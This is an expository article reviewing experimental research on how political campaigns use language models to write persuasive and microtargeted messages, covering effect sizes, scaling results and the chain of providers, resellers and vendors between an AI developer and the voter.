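# Political campaigns' use of persuasive language models and the limits of AI providers' usage policies

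## How campaigns try to persuade voters and where language models come in

A large language model (LLM) is an AI system, trained on text, that writes and converses in response to instructions. Political campaigns, parties and their consultants now use LLMs to write emails, ads and text messages, tailor messages to particular groups of voters, and sometimes talk with voters directly. In experiments, conversations with AI chatbots have shifted people's views of candidates. The companies that develop the models restrict what campaigns may do with them. Ordinary campaign messages change very few votes, and several companies usually stand between an AI developer and the voter who reads the text, which affects how much the experimental findings and the restrictions matter.

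### Persuasion, turnout and fundraising

Campaigns contact people for different reasons. Persuasion tries to change whom a person supports. Turnout work tries to get presumed supporters to vote. Fundraising asks for money, mostly from people who already agree.

Online campaign ads often seek donations rather than try to persuade. *The effects of political advertising on Facebook and Instagram* (Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues, March 2026) examined the presidential ads that a sample of Facebook users saw in the six weeks before the 2020 US election. Ads seeking donations made up 46% of views, ads trying to persuade made up 26%, and ads collecting information about the user made up 17%. Most of the ads went to the party's own supporters.

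Turnout studies measure whether people vote, not whether they change sides, but their results are easy to mistake for persuasion effects. Mann and Haenschen, in *A meta-analysis of voter mobilization tactics by electoral salience*, reanalyzed 240 US field experiments. In midterm and presidential elections, a canvasser's visit raised turnout by 3.05 percentage points among the people the canvasser reached. A text message from an organization with no prior tie to the recipient raised it by 0.22 points among everyone on the list. To compare the two, the canvassing effect must also be averaged over the whole list. Canvassers typically reach 25 to 30% of the people they look for, so that average is a bit less than one point.

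An LLM can help with all of these jobs. It can draft an appeal, or many versions of one, and use the campaign's data to tailor it to a retired teacher or a dairy farmer. This is called microtargeting when the message differs for each person or small group. An LLM can also hold a conversation with a voter, and it can do internal analysis that voters never see, such as summarizing canvassers' notes or an opponent's voting record. A campaign can quickly tell from donations whether a fundraising email worked, but persuasion is harder to measure. Ballots are secret, and someone who tells a canvasser "you've convinced me" may have been going to vote that way all along, so finding out whether a message changed minds requires an experiment.

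### How researchers measure a persuasion effect

A persuasion effect is the average difference in attitude or vote intention between people randomly chosen to see a message and people not shown it. Random assignment is essential because campaigns target their ads. The people who see a Democratic ad are mostly Democrats, so comparing them with everyone else would make the ad look much more effective than it is. Random assignment makes the two groups alike on average in party, age and everything else, so any later difference comes from the ad or from chance.

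*The small effects of political advertising are small regardless of context*, by Coppock, Hill and Vavreck, reports experiments that tested presidential campaign ads in 2016. In each of 29 weeks between March and Election Day, the polling firm YouGov supplied a sample of 1,000 or 2,000 Americans. The researchers randomly assigned some of them to watch one or two current campaign ads and a control group to watch a car insurance ad as a placebo. Everyone then answered the same short survey.

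Suppose a researcher does this with 2,000 people, half in each group, and asks them to rate their support for a candidate from 0 to 100. If the control group averages 49 and the group that saw the message averages 52, the estimated effect is 3 points. The experiments in *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* used a similar scale before and after each participant chatted with an AI.

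How much of that could be luck? People's ratings differ a great deal; say their standard deviation, a measure of spread, is 30 points. The standard error of the difference between the two averages is then

√(30²/1,000 + 30²/1,000) ≈ 1.34 points.

The 95% confidence interval extends about 1.96 standard errors on either side of the estimate, which here gives a range of 0.4 to 5.6 points. If researchers repeated the experiment many times, about 95% of the intervals built this way would contain the true effect. This interval excludes zero, so the result is statistically significant. With only 200 people in each group, the interval for the same 3-point difference would run from about −2.9 to 8.9, and the researcher could not rule out that the message had no effect or backfired.

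A 3-point shift in average support also does not mean that three voters in a hundred changed sides. Everyone might have moved by 3 points, from 30 to 33 or from 70 to 73, without anyone's vote changing. Or 60 of the 1,000 might have moved from 25 to 75 while the rest stayed put, which also raises the average by 3 points but means that six in a hundred crossed the middle of the scale. Better studies therefore ask separately which candidate each person intends to vote for.

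Where the experiment takes place also matters. In a survey experiment, paid participants see the whole message and answer questions minutes later. In a field experiment, a real campaign sends mail or knocks on doors while voters are hearing many other messages. The researchers then measure opinions days or weeks later, or count votes by precinct.

### What ordinary campaigning achieves

*The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections* (Kalla and Broockman, 2017) is the standard reference for field experiments. Kalla and Broockman pooled 40 existing studies of mail, phone calls, canvassing and advertising in US elections, and added nine of their own, run with the canvassing organization Working America. Their best estimate of the effect on candidate choice in general elections was zero. In the existing studies of contact within two months of a general election, the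 average effect was 0.13 percentage points, or about one voter persuaded in 800. The most optimistic estimate they could justify was one in 175.

Other settings gave different answers:

| Setting | Average effect (percentage points) | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| General election, any contact in last two months | 0.13 | −0.29 to 0.55 |
| General election, personal contact in last two months, new studies included | 0.58 | −0.50 to 1.66 |
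| General election, earlier contact, measured immediately | 2.13 | −0.20 to 4.45 |
| General election, earlier contact, measured later | −0.59 | −2.52 to 1.35 |
| Primary elections | 4.51 | −1.40 to 10.42 |
| Ballot measures | 3.23 | 1.44 to 5.03 |

Kalla and Broockman attribute the pattern to party labels and timing. Late in a general election, voters know each candidate's party and have already heard the arguments they care to remember, so one more contact adds little. In primaries and ballot measures, voters have no party label to rely on. The evidence for ballot measures is solid. The evidence for primaries is weaker than their description of "clear significant effects" suggests, because the interval in the table includes zero and is based on seven estimates that vary enormously.

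The Working America studies show this more clearly because the same organization did the canvassing in each. Its canvassers raised support for their candidate in Philadelphia's 2015 Democratic mayoral primary by about 11 points, measured a week later. In Ohio in August 2016, they raised support for the Democratic Senate candidate by roughly 6 points, but the effect had disappeared by election day. Since these canvassers were able to persuade voters, weak canvassing does not explain the zero effects.

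The finding concerns only the effect of one more contact, not what a candidate gains by taking a popular position or getting good press. Kalla and Broockman also found tentative signs that a campaign can persuade voters late in a general election if it first runs experiments to learn which ones are persuadable and then concentrates on them. This approach takes money and skill, and the results supporting it could be due to chance.

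Advertising experiments have produced similar results. In 59 experiments covering 49 ads and 34,000 people, Coppock and colleagues found that a presidential ad moved a candidate's favorability by 0.049 points on a scale from 1 to 5, or about 1.2 points on a scale from 0 to 100. Vote choice moved by 0.7 percentage points, with a standard error of the same size, so the effect was not distinguishable from zero. They also looked for large effects among particular types of ads and groups of voters but found none. Attack ads and positive ads did about equally well, as did ads shown to Democrats, Republicans and independents. An undated *Errata* to the paper corrects eight numbers, none of which changes a conclusion.

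Later research has found effects that are small but not zero. Hewitt, Coppock and colleagues (2024) analyzed every experiment in the archive of Swayable, a company that tests ads for campaigns. The experiments covered 617 ads from 51 campaigns and had over 500,000 respondents. Measured immediately after viewing, the average ad moved vote choice by 2.3 percentage points in 2018 races, 1.2 points in 2020 races below the presidential level, and 0.8 points in the 2020 presidential race. Some ads were 50% more effective than average and others 50% less, but the features that predicted success in one election failed to predict it in the next. Testing many ads and airing the best can therefore give a campaign an advantage over one that relies on intuition.

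Broockman and Kalla (2023), in *When and Why Are Campaigns' Persuasive Effects Small*, tested 291 messages on 113,742 people during the 2020 presidential election. Messages were more persuasive when they were about the candidate voters knew less about and when they contained more information. On this account, voters are hard to persuade because they have already heard most of what the other side has to say, not simply because they refuse to listen. That leaves more room for persuasion in a race for county commissioner than in one for president.

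All of these are survey experiments, and there is good reason to discount their results. Nickerson and Rogers (2020) argued in *Campaigns Influence Election Outcomes Less than You Think* that isolating a message from the noise of a real election probably exaggerates its effect. Thad Kousser and colleagues ran into this problem with a different outcome, trust in elections. Their 2024 field campaign to build that trust among Texas conservatives mostly failed, although similar messages had produced large gains in surveys, according to Scimex's *For sceptical US conservatives, public information campaigns did not increase trust*.

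In the broadest field test so far, Allcott and colleagues removed all political ads from the feeds of randomly chosen Facebook and Instagram users for the last six weeks of the 2020 campaign. Facebook users in the control group saw an average of 23 such ads a week. The removal had no detectable effect on turnout, knowledge or views of Donald Trump. The ads may still have been worth buying, because the results rule out only effects larger than 30 net votes per $1,000 of spending. The paper cites an estimate for television of six votes per $1,000, a price many campaigns would pay.

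The effect of an LLM's message in a survey should be compared with the one or two points that ordinary ads achieve in surveys. Comparing it with the 0.13 points that campaigns achieve in the field would make the LLM look too persuasive, because its effect would probably shrink in the field too.

### From the AI developer to the voter

Suppose a voter gets a text message about a state senate race and replies with a question, and an LLM writes the answer. The provider, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, is the company that developed the model. The vendor is the firm that built the texting service using the model's API, an interface that lets other software use the model. The campaign pays a consultant, who chose the vendor. Often a cloud reseller, such as Amazon Web Services (AWS) or Microsoft, is also involved, running the provider's model in its own data centers and selling access to it.

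The voter, campaign, vendor and model provider may each see only part of this chain. The voter sees a phone number and whatever name the message gives. The campaign may not know which model wrote the reply. The vendor can see the most, since it knows its client, writes the model's standing instructions and can keep the conversations. A provider selling directly to the vendor receives the text of each request, but the account is in the vendor's name. The provider can infer that a campaign is involved if the instructions name a candidate, but not from a request to make a paragraph about property taxes sound friendlier.

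When a customer uses a model through a reseller, the provider may not receive the text at all. Microsoft, which resells OpenAI's models, tells customers that their prompts and the model's outputs "are NOT available to OpenAI". Microsoft's own automated systems look for signs of abuse and may select a sample of a customer's traffic for review, first by AI and then, if necessary, by Microsoft employees. Some customers can get approval to switch off data storage and human review, though automated checks may continue.

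AWS has similar arrangements that vary by model. According to AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection*, a page current in October 2026, AWS keeps all traffic to Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and 5.1 for up to 30 days, though some customers are exempt through the end of the year. For most OpenAI models, it keeps only traffic flagged by a classifier, an automated labeling system. AWS does not share the retained text with Anthropic or OpenAI. These terms can change quickly. In June 2026, the security analysts at Securosis reported that customers could use Fable 5 through AWS only if they agreed to share their prompts and outputs with Anthropic.

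A provider's usage policy, the contract terms governing what customers may do with its models, can still bind a customer who buys through a reseller. But the reseller then holds the evidence of any breach.

An open-weight model removes the provider from the chain. Its developer publishes the weights, the numbers the model learned in training, so that anyone can download the model and run it on their own machines. The developer can attach a license, but it receives no prompts and has no account to suspend. OpenAI's gpt-oss models are open-weight. Customers can also rent them through AWS, which exempts these models from the retention rule it applies to OpenAI's other models. A vendor could move its texting service from a provider's API to an open-weight model overnight, and neither the campaign nor the voter could tell unless the writing got noticeably worse.

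## Experiments on single messages written by language models

Much of what campaigns send voters is one-way, such as emails, texts and leaflets. To test whether an LLM can write persuasive messages of this kind, researchers run survey experiments in which some people read a short argument written by the model. Often another group reads a human-written text on the same topic, which shows whether a campaign's messages would be less persuasive if the model wrote them.

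### Early models against human writers

Two early comparisons used GPT-3 and GPT-3.5, OpenAI models from 2020 and 2022. Their results are outdated as a guide to what AI can write now, but even these models came close to human authors.

Goldstein, Chao and colleagues (2024), in *How persuasive is AI-generated propaganda?*, started from six articles, each on a different topic, that investigators had linked to covert Iranian or Russian campaigns. For each article, they gave GPT-3 a sentence or two stating its main point, plus three unrelated propaganda articles as examples of style, and had it write three versions. In December 2021, 8,221 US adults each read articles on two of the topics. As a control, the participants also said whether they agreed with the main claims of the other four articles without reading anything about them.

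Among people who read no article, 24.4% agreed with the claims, compared with 47.4% of those who read the original propaganda and 43.5% of those who read GPT-3's. Effects of 19 to 23 percentage points are very large for political persuasion, and the choice of claims probably explains much of their size. One claim was that Saudi Arabia had promised to help pay for the US–Mexico border wall. Few people have a settled view about this, and the researchers asked participants about it right after showing them an article that asserted it. A campaign should not expect effects this large when it argues about abortion or a sitting senator.

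GPT-3's shortfall of 3.9 points was easy to fix. Two of its 18 articles had failed to make the intended claim, and dropping them raised agreement to 45.6%. Better-written instructions and examples raised it to 46.4%. Neither figure differed significantly from the original propaganda's. With the better instructions and only the best of the three articles on each topic, agreement reached 52.7%. That last figure overstates the model's performance, because the researchers used the same survey answers to identify the best articles, some of which probably ranked highest by chance.

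Bai, Voelkel and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-generated messages can persuade humans on policy issues*, tested topics closer to ordinary politics. They ran three experiments in late 2022 with 4,829 Americans, who rated their support for a policy from 0 to 100 before and after reading a message. For each issue, 50 laypeople wrote the human messages, competing for a $100 bonus for the most persuasive one. Another group read an AI message that someone else had picked as the best of five. The table gives effects in points, with 95% confidence intervals, relative to a control group that read about a topic such as the history of skiing.

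| Policy | AI message | Human message | AI message picked by a person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public smoking ban (1,203 people) | 3.62 (1.92 to 5.32) | 3.36 (1.67 to 5.05) | 5.04 (3.26 to 6.82) |
| Assault weapons ban (2,016 people) | 1.81 (0.69 to 2.93) | 2.35 (1.23 to 3.47) | 2.35 (1.23 to 3.46) |
| Carbon tax, child tax credit, parental leave or automatic voter registration (1,610 people) | 3.15 (2.31 to 3.99) | not tested | not tested |

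The AI and human messages did about equally well, but the estimates are imprecise. On the assault weapons ban, the interval for the difference runs from 1.74 points worse for the AI to 0.70 points better, and 1.74 points is nearly as large as the effect of the AI message itself. Having a person pick the message added an estimated 0.94 points across the two issues, with an interval that just includes zero.

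In exploratory analyses of the first two experiments, the AI messages were more persuasive among Democrats and people who already leaned toward the policy. So part of the measured effect came from strengthening supporters' views rather than winning over opponents. Readers rated the writers of the AI messages as better informed, more logical and less angry, and the human writers as better storytellers. About 94% of the people who read an AI message thought a human had written it.

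*A meta-analysis of the persuasive power of large language models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) pooled 12 comparisons of AI and human persuaders from seven studies, including these two. AI was more persuasive by 0.02 standard deviations, with an interval from −0.048 to 0.093. If opinions on a 100-point scale have a standard deviation of 30, that interval runs from 1.4 points worse than humans to 2.8 points better. The results varied more between studies than chance would explain. Five of the comparisons involved live conversation, and none of the seven single-text comparisons used a model newer than GPT-4.

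Comparing models with laypeople is also a weak test, since a campaign would be replacing a staffer or a consultant. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) compares newer models with elite debaters, but in live exchanges, where speed and stamina matter more than they do in a leaflet.

### Why bigger models add little

GPT-3 could nearly match people at political persuasion, which left open whether a much larger model would be far more persuasive than they are. *Scaling language model size yields diminishing returns for single-message political persuasion* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) tested 24 models in April and May 2024. They ranged from a model with 70 million parameters, or weights, to GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3 Opus, then among the most capable models available. The researchers gave the 22 open-weight models the same training in following instructions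 and none in persuasion.

The preprint *Evidence of a log scaling law for political persuasion* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment with 720 messages of about 200 words, written by language models on ten US policy issues, such as border restrictions and work requirements for Medicaid. The researchers randomly assigned 75% of the 25,982 participants, all US adults, to an AI message, 5% to a human-written message and 20% to no message. Participants then rated their agreement with one policy position on a scale from 0 to 100.

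A message from a model of average size moved opinion by 5.77 points (95% interval 4.07 to 7.48). Larger models did better, roughly according to this formula:

gain in points = 1.26 × ln(new size ÷ old size).

Doubling a model's size therefore adds about 0.9 points, and making it ten times larger adds about 2.9. For a model with 7 billion parameters, the first 2.9 points would take 63 billion more parameters, and the next 2.9 would take another 630 billion. In direct comparisons, neither GPT-4 Turbo nor Claude 3 Opus was significantly more persuasive than Qwen1.5-7B, a model small enough to run on a laptop. No model was significantly more persuasive than the human-written texts, which the researchers had chosen because they had worked in an earlier experiment.

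Larger models seem to have been more persuasive mostly because they were better at completing the task. Hackenburg and colleagues scored each message on three yes-or-no questions: whether it was legible, whether it was about the assigned issue, and whether it argued for the assigned side. Models that averaged 2 or less out of 3 persuaded nobody, while persuasiveness rose steeply between 2.5 and 3. Once the researchers adjusted for this score, size no longer significantly predicted persuasion. Message length, reading level, and emotional or moral language did not predict it either. The smallest models often produced garbled or off-topic text, so extra size helped them a lot. GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3 Opus already scored a perfect 3, so on this account extra size would not make them more persuasive.

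This explanation is plausible but incomplete. The researchers could not randomly assign coherence to models, so the score may be a proxy for another quality they did not measure. Competent and brilliant paragraphs both score 3, so the analysis cannot rule out a benefit from brilliance. The format probably matters too. A 200-word message has room for only a few facts and no chance to answer the reader's objection, so a model with more knowledge has little opportunity to use it.

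How much the curve flattens beyond the 2024 models is also uncertain. In an unplanned analysis, Hackenburg and colleagues found that a curve that levels off faster fit the data best. It predicts that a model with 30 trillion parameters would be only 1.25 points more persuasive than one with 300 billion, while the formula above, from the planned analysis, predicts a gain of 5.8 points. When the researchers left out one model at a time and predicted its result from the others, the two curves had similar errors, 1.40 and 1.47. A ceiling just above the 2024 models is thus a reasonable guess, but the researchers did not observe one. Developers also improve models in ways other than making them larger.

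The more useful result for a campaign may be that effects varied more between messages than between models. After accounting for model size, the estimated standard deviation was 3.4 points between messages and 1.0 between models. A campaign would probably gain more by having one model write thirty drafts and finding the best than by switching to a better model. LLMs have made drafts nearly free, but testing them still costs money. Even with 1,000 readers per draft and 1,000 in a control group, the margin of error on each estimate is about 2.6 points, if opinions vary as much as in the earlier example.

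### Tests with newer models

Researchers have since shifted toward studying conversations with language models. In *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, Chen, Kalla and Le (2026) criticized earlier work for relying on outdated models, but they tested GPT-5 and its contemporaries only as chatbots. There is less evidence on single messages written by newer models, and it comes from experiments with somewhat different aims.

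The largest of these experiments is in *How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions*, by Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues (2026). In 2025, UK adults wrote a paragraph explaining their view of a political proposal. Claude Sonnet 4, DeepSeek V3 or ChatGPT-4o then wrote another version. The experiment used only AI versions based on the same person's bullet points. The writers could edit the AI's version but mostly left it unchanged. In June 2026, 7,996 new readers gave their opinions before and after reading some of these paragraphs, without being told who or what had written them. The AI-assisted paragraphs moved readers' opinions 1.41 points further than the writers' own paragraphs did, a statistically significant difference.

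The 1.41-point average combines two sets of paragraph pairs that the researchers deliberately selected. In 200 pairs, the AI had greatly changed how the writer came across, for instance by making them seem clearer or better informed, and its advantage was 2.87 points. In the other 200, it had changed that impression little, and there was no detectable advantage. The average therefore depends on this particular mix of extremes. In the main study, the AI changed readers' impressions most when the person's own writing was weak. The writers were also explaining an opinion, whereas Bai and colleagues' writers were competing for a bonus. A campaign volunteer who struggles with prose might gain a good deal from these models, while a professional copywriter might gain nothing.

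*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) indirectly tests whether larger models write more persuasive single messages. Its experiments were mainly about chatbots, but some UK participants read a 200-word message instead. Conversation moved opinion more than the message did, by 2.94 points (41%) for GPT-4o and 3.60 points (52%) for the larger GPT-4.5. Dividing each difference in points by its percentage implies that each model's message moved opinion by about 7 points, even though GPT-4.5 took an estimated five times as much computing power to train. This comparison is only suggestive because the two figures come from separate experiments, but it is consistent with the idea that size adds little. *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) found that neither conversation nor tailoring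 had a clear advantage over a generic message.

*Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion* (Dalmiere, Marchand and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which language models wrote texts on ten issues, tailored to each of 835 American readers. GPT-4's texts changed attitudes no more than neutral ones did (a difference of −0.01 standard deviations). With about 167 people per group, though, the margin of error is around 0.2 standard deviations, so the experiment could easily have missed a small effect. The researchers also trained an open-weight model with only 8 billion parameters on persuasive arguments. Its texts then changed attitudes by 0.30 standard deviations more than those of an earlier version trained on conspiracy websites. That is an odd baseline, but the result suggests that a vendor might get more from specialized training than from a larger model.

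Language models may have a clearer advantage in writing fundraising copy. In *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?* (2026), participants read posts from charities and could donate part of a ten-cent bonus. GPT-4.5's appeals outperformed human ones, including those by laypeople with a financial incentive to raise as much as possible. Giving up to ten cents to charity is very different from giving $50 to a candidate, but the participants were giving away their own money.

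### What a survey leaves out

These experiments support the fairly strong claim that a model can produce a text about as persuasive as an amateur's in seconds, for a fraction of a cent. Campaigns and propagandists can therefore write more. *Generative propaganda*, a study of a state-backed website called DC Weekly, found that AI tools helped the site publish more articles on a wider range of subjects.

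The experiments are much weaker evidence of how the texts would affect an election. The texts had effects of 2 to 6 points, compared with one or two points for campaign ads in surveys, but human-written texts in the same experiments did about as well. The difference from ads is probably due to the subject, because participants were judging policies, not candidates with party labels. The results are therefore more relevant to a ballot measure than to a Senate race.

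Researchers also pay participants to read the messages and exclude many who are inattentive. Bai and colleagues started with 2,096 people for the smoking experiment and analyzed 1,203, after removing people who failed an attention check, people who already supported the ban almost completely, and some others. A campaign's mailing list includes people who delete its emails without reading them. If one recipient in ten reads a message, a 3-point effect among readers averages 0.3 points across the mailing list, and the people who open it are likely to be supporters already.

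Finally, participants read one side's message and answered immediately, without seeing the opponent's reply. Neither Bai and colleagues nor Hackenburg and colleagues checked weeks later whether the change in participants' views had lasted. The support that Working America's canvassers won in Ohio in August 2016 was gone by election day. There is no obvious reason why the effect of a 200-word message should last longer than that of a doorstep conversation, particularly when the other campaign can use the same model to write its reply.

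## Experiments on tailoring messages to the voter

A campaign that already has a good message might do better by sending different messages to different voters. Cambridge Analytica, a consulting firm, made this idea notorious when it used Facebook data on some 50 million voters to target ads in the 2016 US presidential election. The firm probably exaggerated when it said it could sway people by exploiting their psychological weaknesses. Writing a separate message for every voter was impractical then, but LLMs have made it feasible.

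### Guessing and writing

In microtargeting, a campaign infers something about a voter, such as party, age or personality, and then chooses or writes a message to fit. *Targeting and/or tailoring* (Gahn and Kruschinski, 2026) draws a related distinction between targeting, which is deciding who will see an ad, and tailoring, which is adapting the ad to those people. A campaign can target without tailoring, for example by sending its standard leaflet only to undecided voters.

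LLMs mainly make tailored messages cheaper to write. Campaigns could already buy voter databases with people's age, party and address, and researchers could predict personality from Facebook likes years before ChatGPT. LLMs can also guess people's politics from what they write online, according to *LLMs Can Infer Political Alignment from Online Conversations* (2026). But a campaign that knows a voter is a 60-year-old Republican still doesn't know which message will persuade her. Finding that out takes experiments on real people, and LLMs don't make participants cheaper to recruit.

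### How much targeting can add

The gain from targeting is the average effect when each group gets its best message, minus the effect of the best single message for everyone. Let w(g) be group g's share of the voters and e(m, g) the effect of message m on that group. Then

gain = Σ w(g) × max e(m, g) − max Σ w(g) × e(m, g),

where "max" picks the best message, separately for each group before the minus sign and once for everybody after it. Suppose there are two groups of equal size and two messages:

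| Strategy | Effect on group 1 (points) | Effect on group 2 (points) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Send A to everyone | 6 | 2 | 4 |
| Send B to everyone | 3 | 4 | 3.5 |
| Send A to group 1 and B to group 2 | 6 | 4 | 5 |

The best single message yields 4 points and targeting yields 5, so targeting adds 1 point. It helps only because different messages work best for different groups. If B moved group 2 by just 1 point, A would be the best message for both groups and targeting would add nothing, even though A moves group 1 three times as much as group 2.

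The gain from tailoring shrinks quickly when the campaign puts voters in the wrong group. A member of group 1 who wrongly gets B moves 3 points less, and a member of group 2 who wrongly gets A moves 2 points less. If the campaign misplaces a share q of each group, the gain is therefore 1 − 2.5q. Misplacing 20% of voters halves the gain, and misplacing 40% eliminates it. Assigning voters by coin toss would do worse than sending everyone A.

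Such mistakes are common. *Targeted Issue Messages and Voting Behavior* describes campaigns' estimates of what voters think as "not foolproof", and some voters will get a message about an issue on which they disagree with the candidate. Ad platforms also introduce errors. *Systematic discrepancies in the delivery of political ads on Facebook and Instagram* (2023) examined more than 80,000 ads from Germany's 2021 federal election and found large differences between the audiences the parties had targeted and the people who saw the ads.

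The campaign also has to estimate the numbers in the table, which gets harder as the groups get smaller. Suppose it tests each message on 1,000 members of group 2, whose opinions have a standard deviation of 30 points. It will wrongly conclude that A is better for them about 7% of the time. Now suppose it divides voters into 16 groups by four yes-or-no traits and tests each message on 2,000 people, 125 from each group. If the true difference between the messages in a group is 2 points, the campaign will pick the wrong one about 30% of the time.

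### Choosing among tested ads

Tappin, Wittenberg and colleagues directly measured the gain from targeting in *Quantifying the Potential Persuasive Returns to Political Microtargeting* (2023). According to MIT News' *Study*, they ran survey experiments in two phases in 2022. In the first, more than 23,000 Americans either watched one of many video ads promoting a policy or, as a control group, got only basic information about it. The policy was either the US Citizenship Act of 2021, an immigration bill, or a universal basic income. The researchers then trained a statistical model on the results to predict which ad would work best on which kind of person.

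In the second phase, the researchers put each of more than 5,000 new participants in a control group or showed them a randomly chosen ad, the ad that had done best overall, or the ad the model picked for them based on one to four personal traits. Using new participants matters because some ads will have done well in the first phase by luck.

Targeting by one trait, such as party affiliation, was up to 70% more persuasive than showing everyone the best single ad. Adding more traits brought no further benefit. The absolute gain may be small. If the best single ad moves support by 2 points, for example, targeting would move it by up to 3.4 points. The gain differed substantially between the two policies, and it was smaller in another experiment that simulated a less common kind of campaign.

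This is the best evidence that targeting can work, and it required no LLM. However, the researchers had to show ads to 23,000 people before they could match any ad to a voter. David Rand, one of the researchers, told MIT News that a company selling widgets on Facebook can see who buys them and keep improving its targeting, but campaigns struggle to get reliable information about how people vote.

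### Writing a message for each person

Campaigns can avoid the expense of testing by having the model judge what would suit each reader. *Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models* (Hackenburg and Margetts, 2024) tested this approach with GPT-4 and 8,587 US adults. Participants reported ten attributes that campaigns can find in voter databases or might plausibly collect, including age, occupation, religion and party. While each participant waited, a web application inserted some of these into GPT-4's instructions, and GPT-4 wrote about 200 words in favor of one of four policy positions.

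The researchers gave 64% of participants a message tailored to one to nine of their own attributes, and 16% a message GPT-4 wrote without any personal data. Another 10% got a message tailored to attributes that were not theirs, and 10% read nothing. The table shows how many percentage points each kind of message added to support for the position, compared with reading nothing.

| Issue | Untargeted | Tailored to the reader | Tailored to false attributes |
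|---|---|---|---|
| Digital privacy | 6.37 | 8.02 | 8.03 |
| Sanctions on China | 11.94 | 7.29 | 4.21 |
| Support for NATO | 8.37 | 5.62 | 0.96 |
| Renewable energy | 1.07 | 0.41 | 0.14 |
| Weighted average | 6.20 | 4.83 | 3.12 |

On average, the tailored messages did 1.37 points worse than the untargeted ones, but the difference was not statistically significant (P = 0.226; chance alone would produce a gap at least this large about 23% of the time). That P value implies a 95% confidence interval from roughly −3.6 to 0.9 points. The experiment is therefore decent evidence that tailoring with these instructions does not add much more than a point on average, but weak evidence that it backfires. On China and NATO, though, the tailored messages were significantly worse.

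More data didn't measurably help either, as each additional attribute was associated with a gain of 0.13 points, which was not distinguishable from zero. Messages tailored to false attributes were half as persuasive as untargeted ones, a statistically significant difference. A campaign with inaccurate voter data could therefore win less support with tailored messages than with untargeted ones.

In principle, the gain from targeting can't be negative, because a campaign can always send everyone the same message. The measured gain can be negative here because GPT-4 had to guess which message was best for each reader, as nobody had tested that. Hackenburg and Margetts suggest that the strongest arguments may concern the issue itself and not the reader. In a 200-word message about NATO, a sentence aimed at the reader's occupation leaves less room for those arguments. GPT-4 may also have had a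 poor idea of what particular groups believe, or have written to every Democrat as if all Democrats were alike.

Teeny and Matz objected that this result does not rule out effective personalized persuasion by AI. Hackenburg and Margetts agreed in *Reply to Teeny and Matz* (2024). They had tested one model with one set of instructions, and they expected other experiments to find an advantage from tailoring.

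The most similar later experiments did not find a gain from tailoring. In May 2024, Argyle and colleagues tested GPT-4's messages about immigration on 1,862 Americans, and its messages about teachers' political views in the classroom on 1,819. Generic messages, tailored messages and two kinds of conversation each moved attitudes by about 2.5 to 4 points. The researchers designed the experiments to detect differences of at least 2 points, so they could easily have missed a 1-point gain.

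Argyle and colleagues also examined what GPT-4 had changed by having another model summarize each text's main argument in one sentence, then comparing the summaries. The tailored and generic texts differed in presentation, but their main arguments overlapped heavily. In the earlier example's terms, GPT-4 was writing slightly different versions of message A for everyone, but targeting helps only if some people find a different message, B, more convincing.

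Hackenburg and colleagues likewise found only a small effect of personalization in their 77,000-person study of chatbots.

### Matching ads to personality

Age and party may simply be the wrong traits to use. Simchon, Edwards and Lewandowsky (2024), in *The persuasive effects of political microtargeting*, tailored ads to a personality trait called openness to experience. People high in openness seek out novelty, and people low in it prefer the familiar. The researchers took ten real political ads from Facebook and used a language model to estimate how open a person each would appeal to. UK participants rated how persuasive they found every ad on a scale from 1 to 5 and filled in a personality questionnaire. For each person and ad, the researchers calculated

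mismatch = |person's openness − ad's openness|,

with both measured in standard deviations from their averages.

Ratings fell by 0.07 for each unit of mismatch in a study of 440 people and by 0.08 in a repeat with 804. The researchers then had GPT-3 and ChatGPT rewrite ads in two versions, one for people high in openness and one for people low in it. The effect of mismatch was 0.01 for GPT-3's ads, which was not statistically significant, and 0.03 for ChatGPT's, equivalent to less than 1 point on a scale from 0 to 100.

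Simchon and colleagues argue that even small effects matter across an electorate. In their simulation, removing a typical mismatch would persuade 2,490 more people out of every 100,000. They count people as persuaded when their rating of the ad rises past the middle of the scale, so the figure is not an estimate of votes gained. Nobody in these studies reported a change of opinion or vote. The researchers cite a correlation of 0.41 between such ratings and people's attitudes or intentions, which leaves most of the variation in attitudes unexplained. *Sensed but Not Told* (2026) cites experiments in which changing a chatbot's emotional language and apparent personality affected how much people trusted it but did not consistently change what they donated.

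The effect of matching is small but seems to be real. In *Warning people that they are being microtargeted fails to eliminate persuasive advantage*, Carrella, Simchon and colleagues (2025) ran three more studies of personality-matched political ads, and the advantage persisted even when a popup warned people about it. Campaigns may have more to gain from choosing better ads. In *Our intuitions about political advertising are poor*, Stafford argues that campaign staff probably lose a lot of persuasion because they are bad at judging how an ad will affect people unlike themselves.

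### Debates with GPT-4

The result most often cited as proof of AI microtargeting comes from live debates. Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2025), in *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*, had 900 Americans each debate either GPT-4 or another participant for about ten minutes. The researchers randomly assigned each participant a side and a topic, such as whether students should wear school uniforms. In half of the conditions, the opponent received the participant's gender, age, ethnicity, education, employment status and political affiliation. Participants rated their agreement with the proposition from 1 to 5 before and after the debate, and the researchers measured movement toward the opponent's side.

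They compared each kind of opponent with a human who had no personal data:

| Opponent | Change in the odds of greater agreement with the opponent | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 with personal data | +81.2% | +26.0% to +160.7% |
| GPT-4 without personal data | +21.9% | −16.2% to +77.3% |
| Human with personal data | −15.7% | −42.2% to +23.0% |

Odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. Odds 81.2% higher mean that GPT-4 with personal data was more persuasive than a human 64.4% of the time (1.812 ÷ 2.812), excluding ties.

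This figure compares a model that had data with humans who had none, so it doesn't measure the effect of personalization. Dalmiere and colleagues nevertheless cited it in October 2026 as evidence of a consensus that personalization plays a decisive role. They tailored the messages from all of their models, so their own experiment can't show whether tailoring helps.

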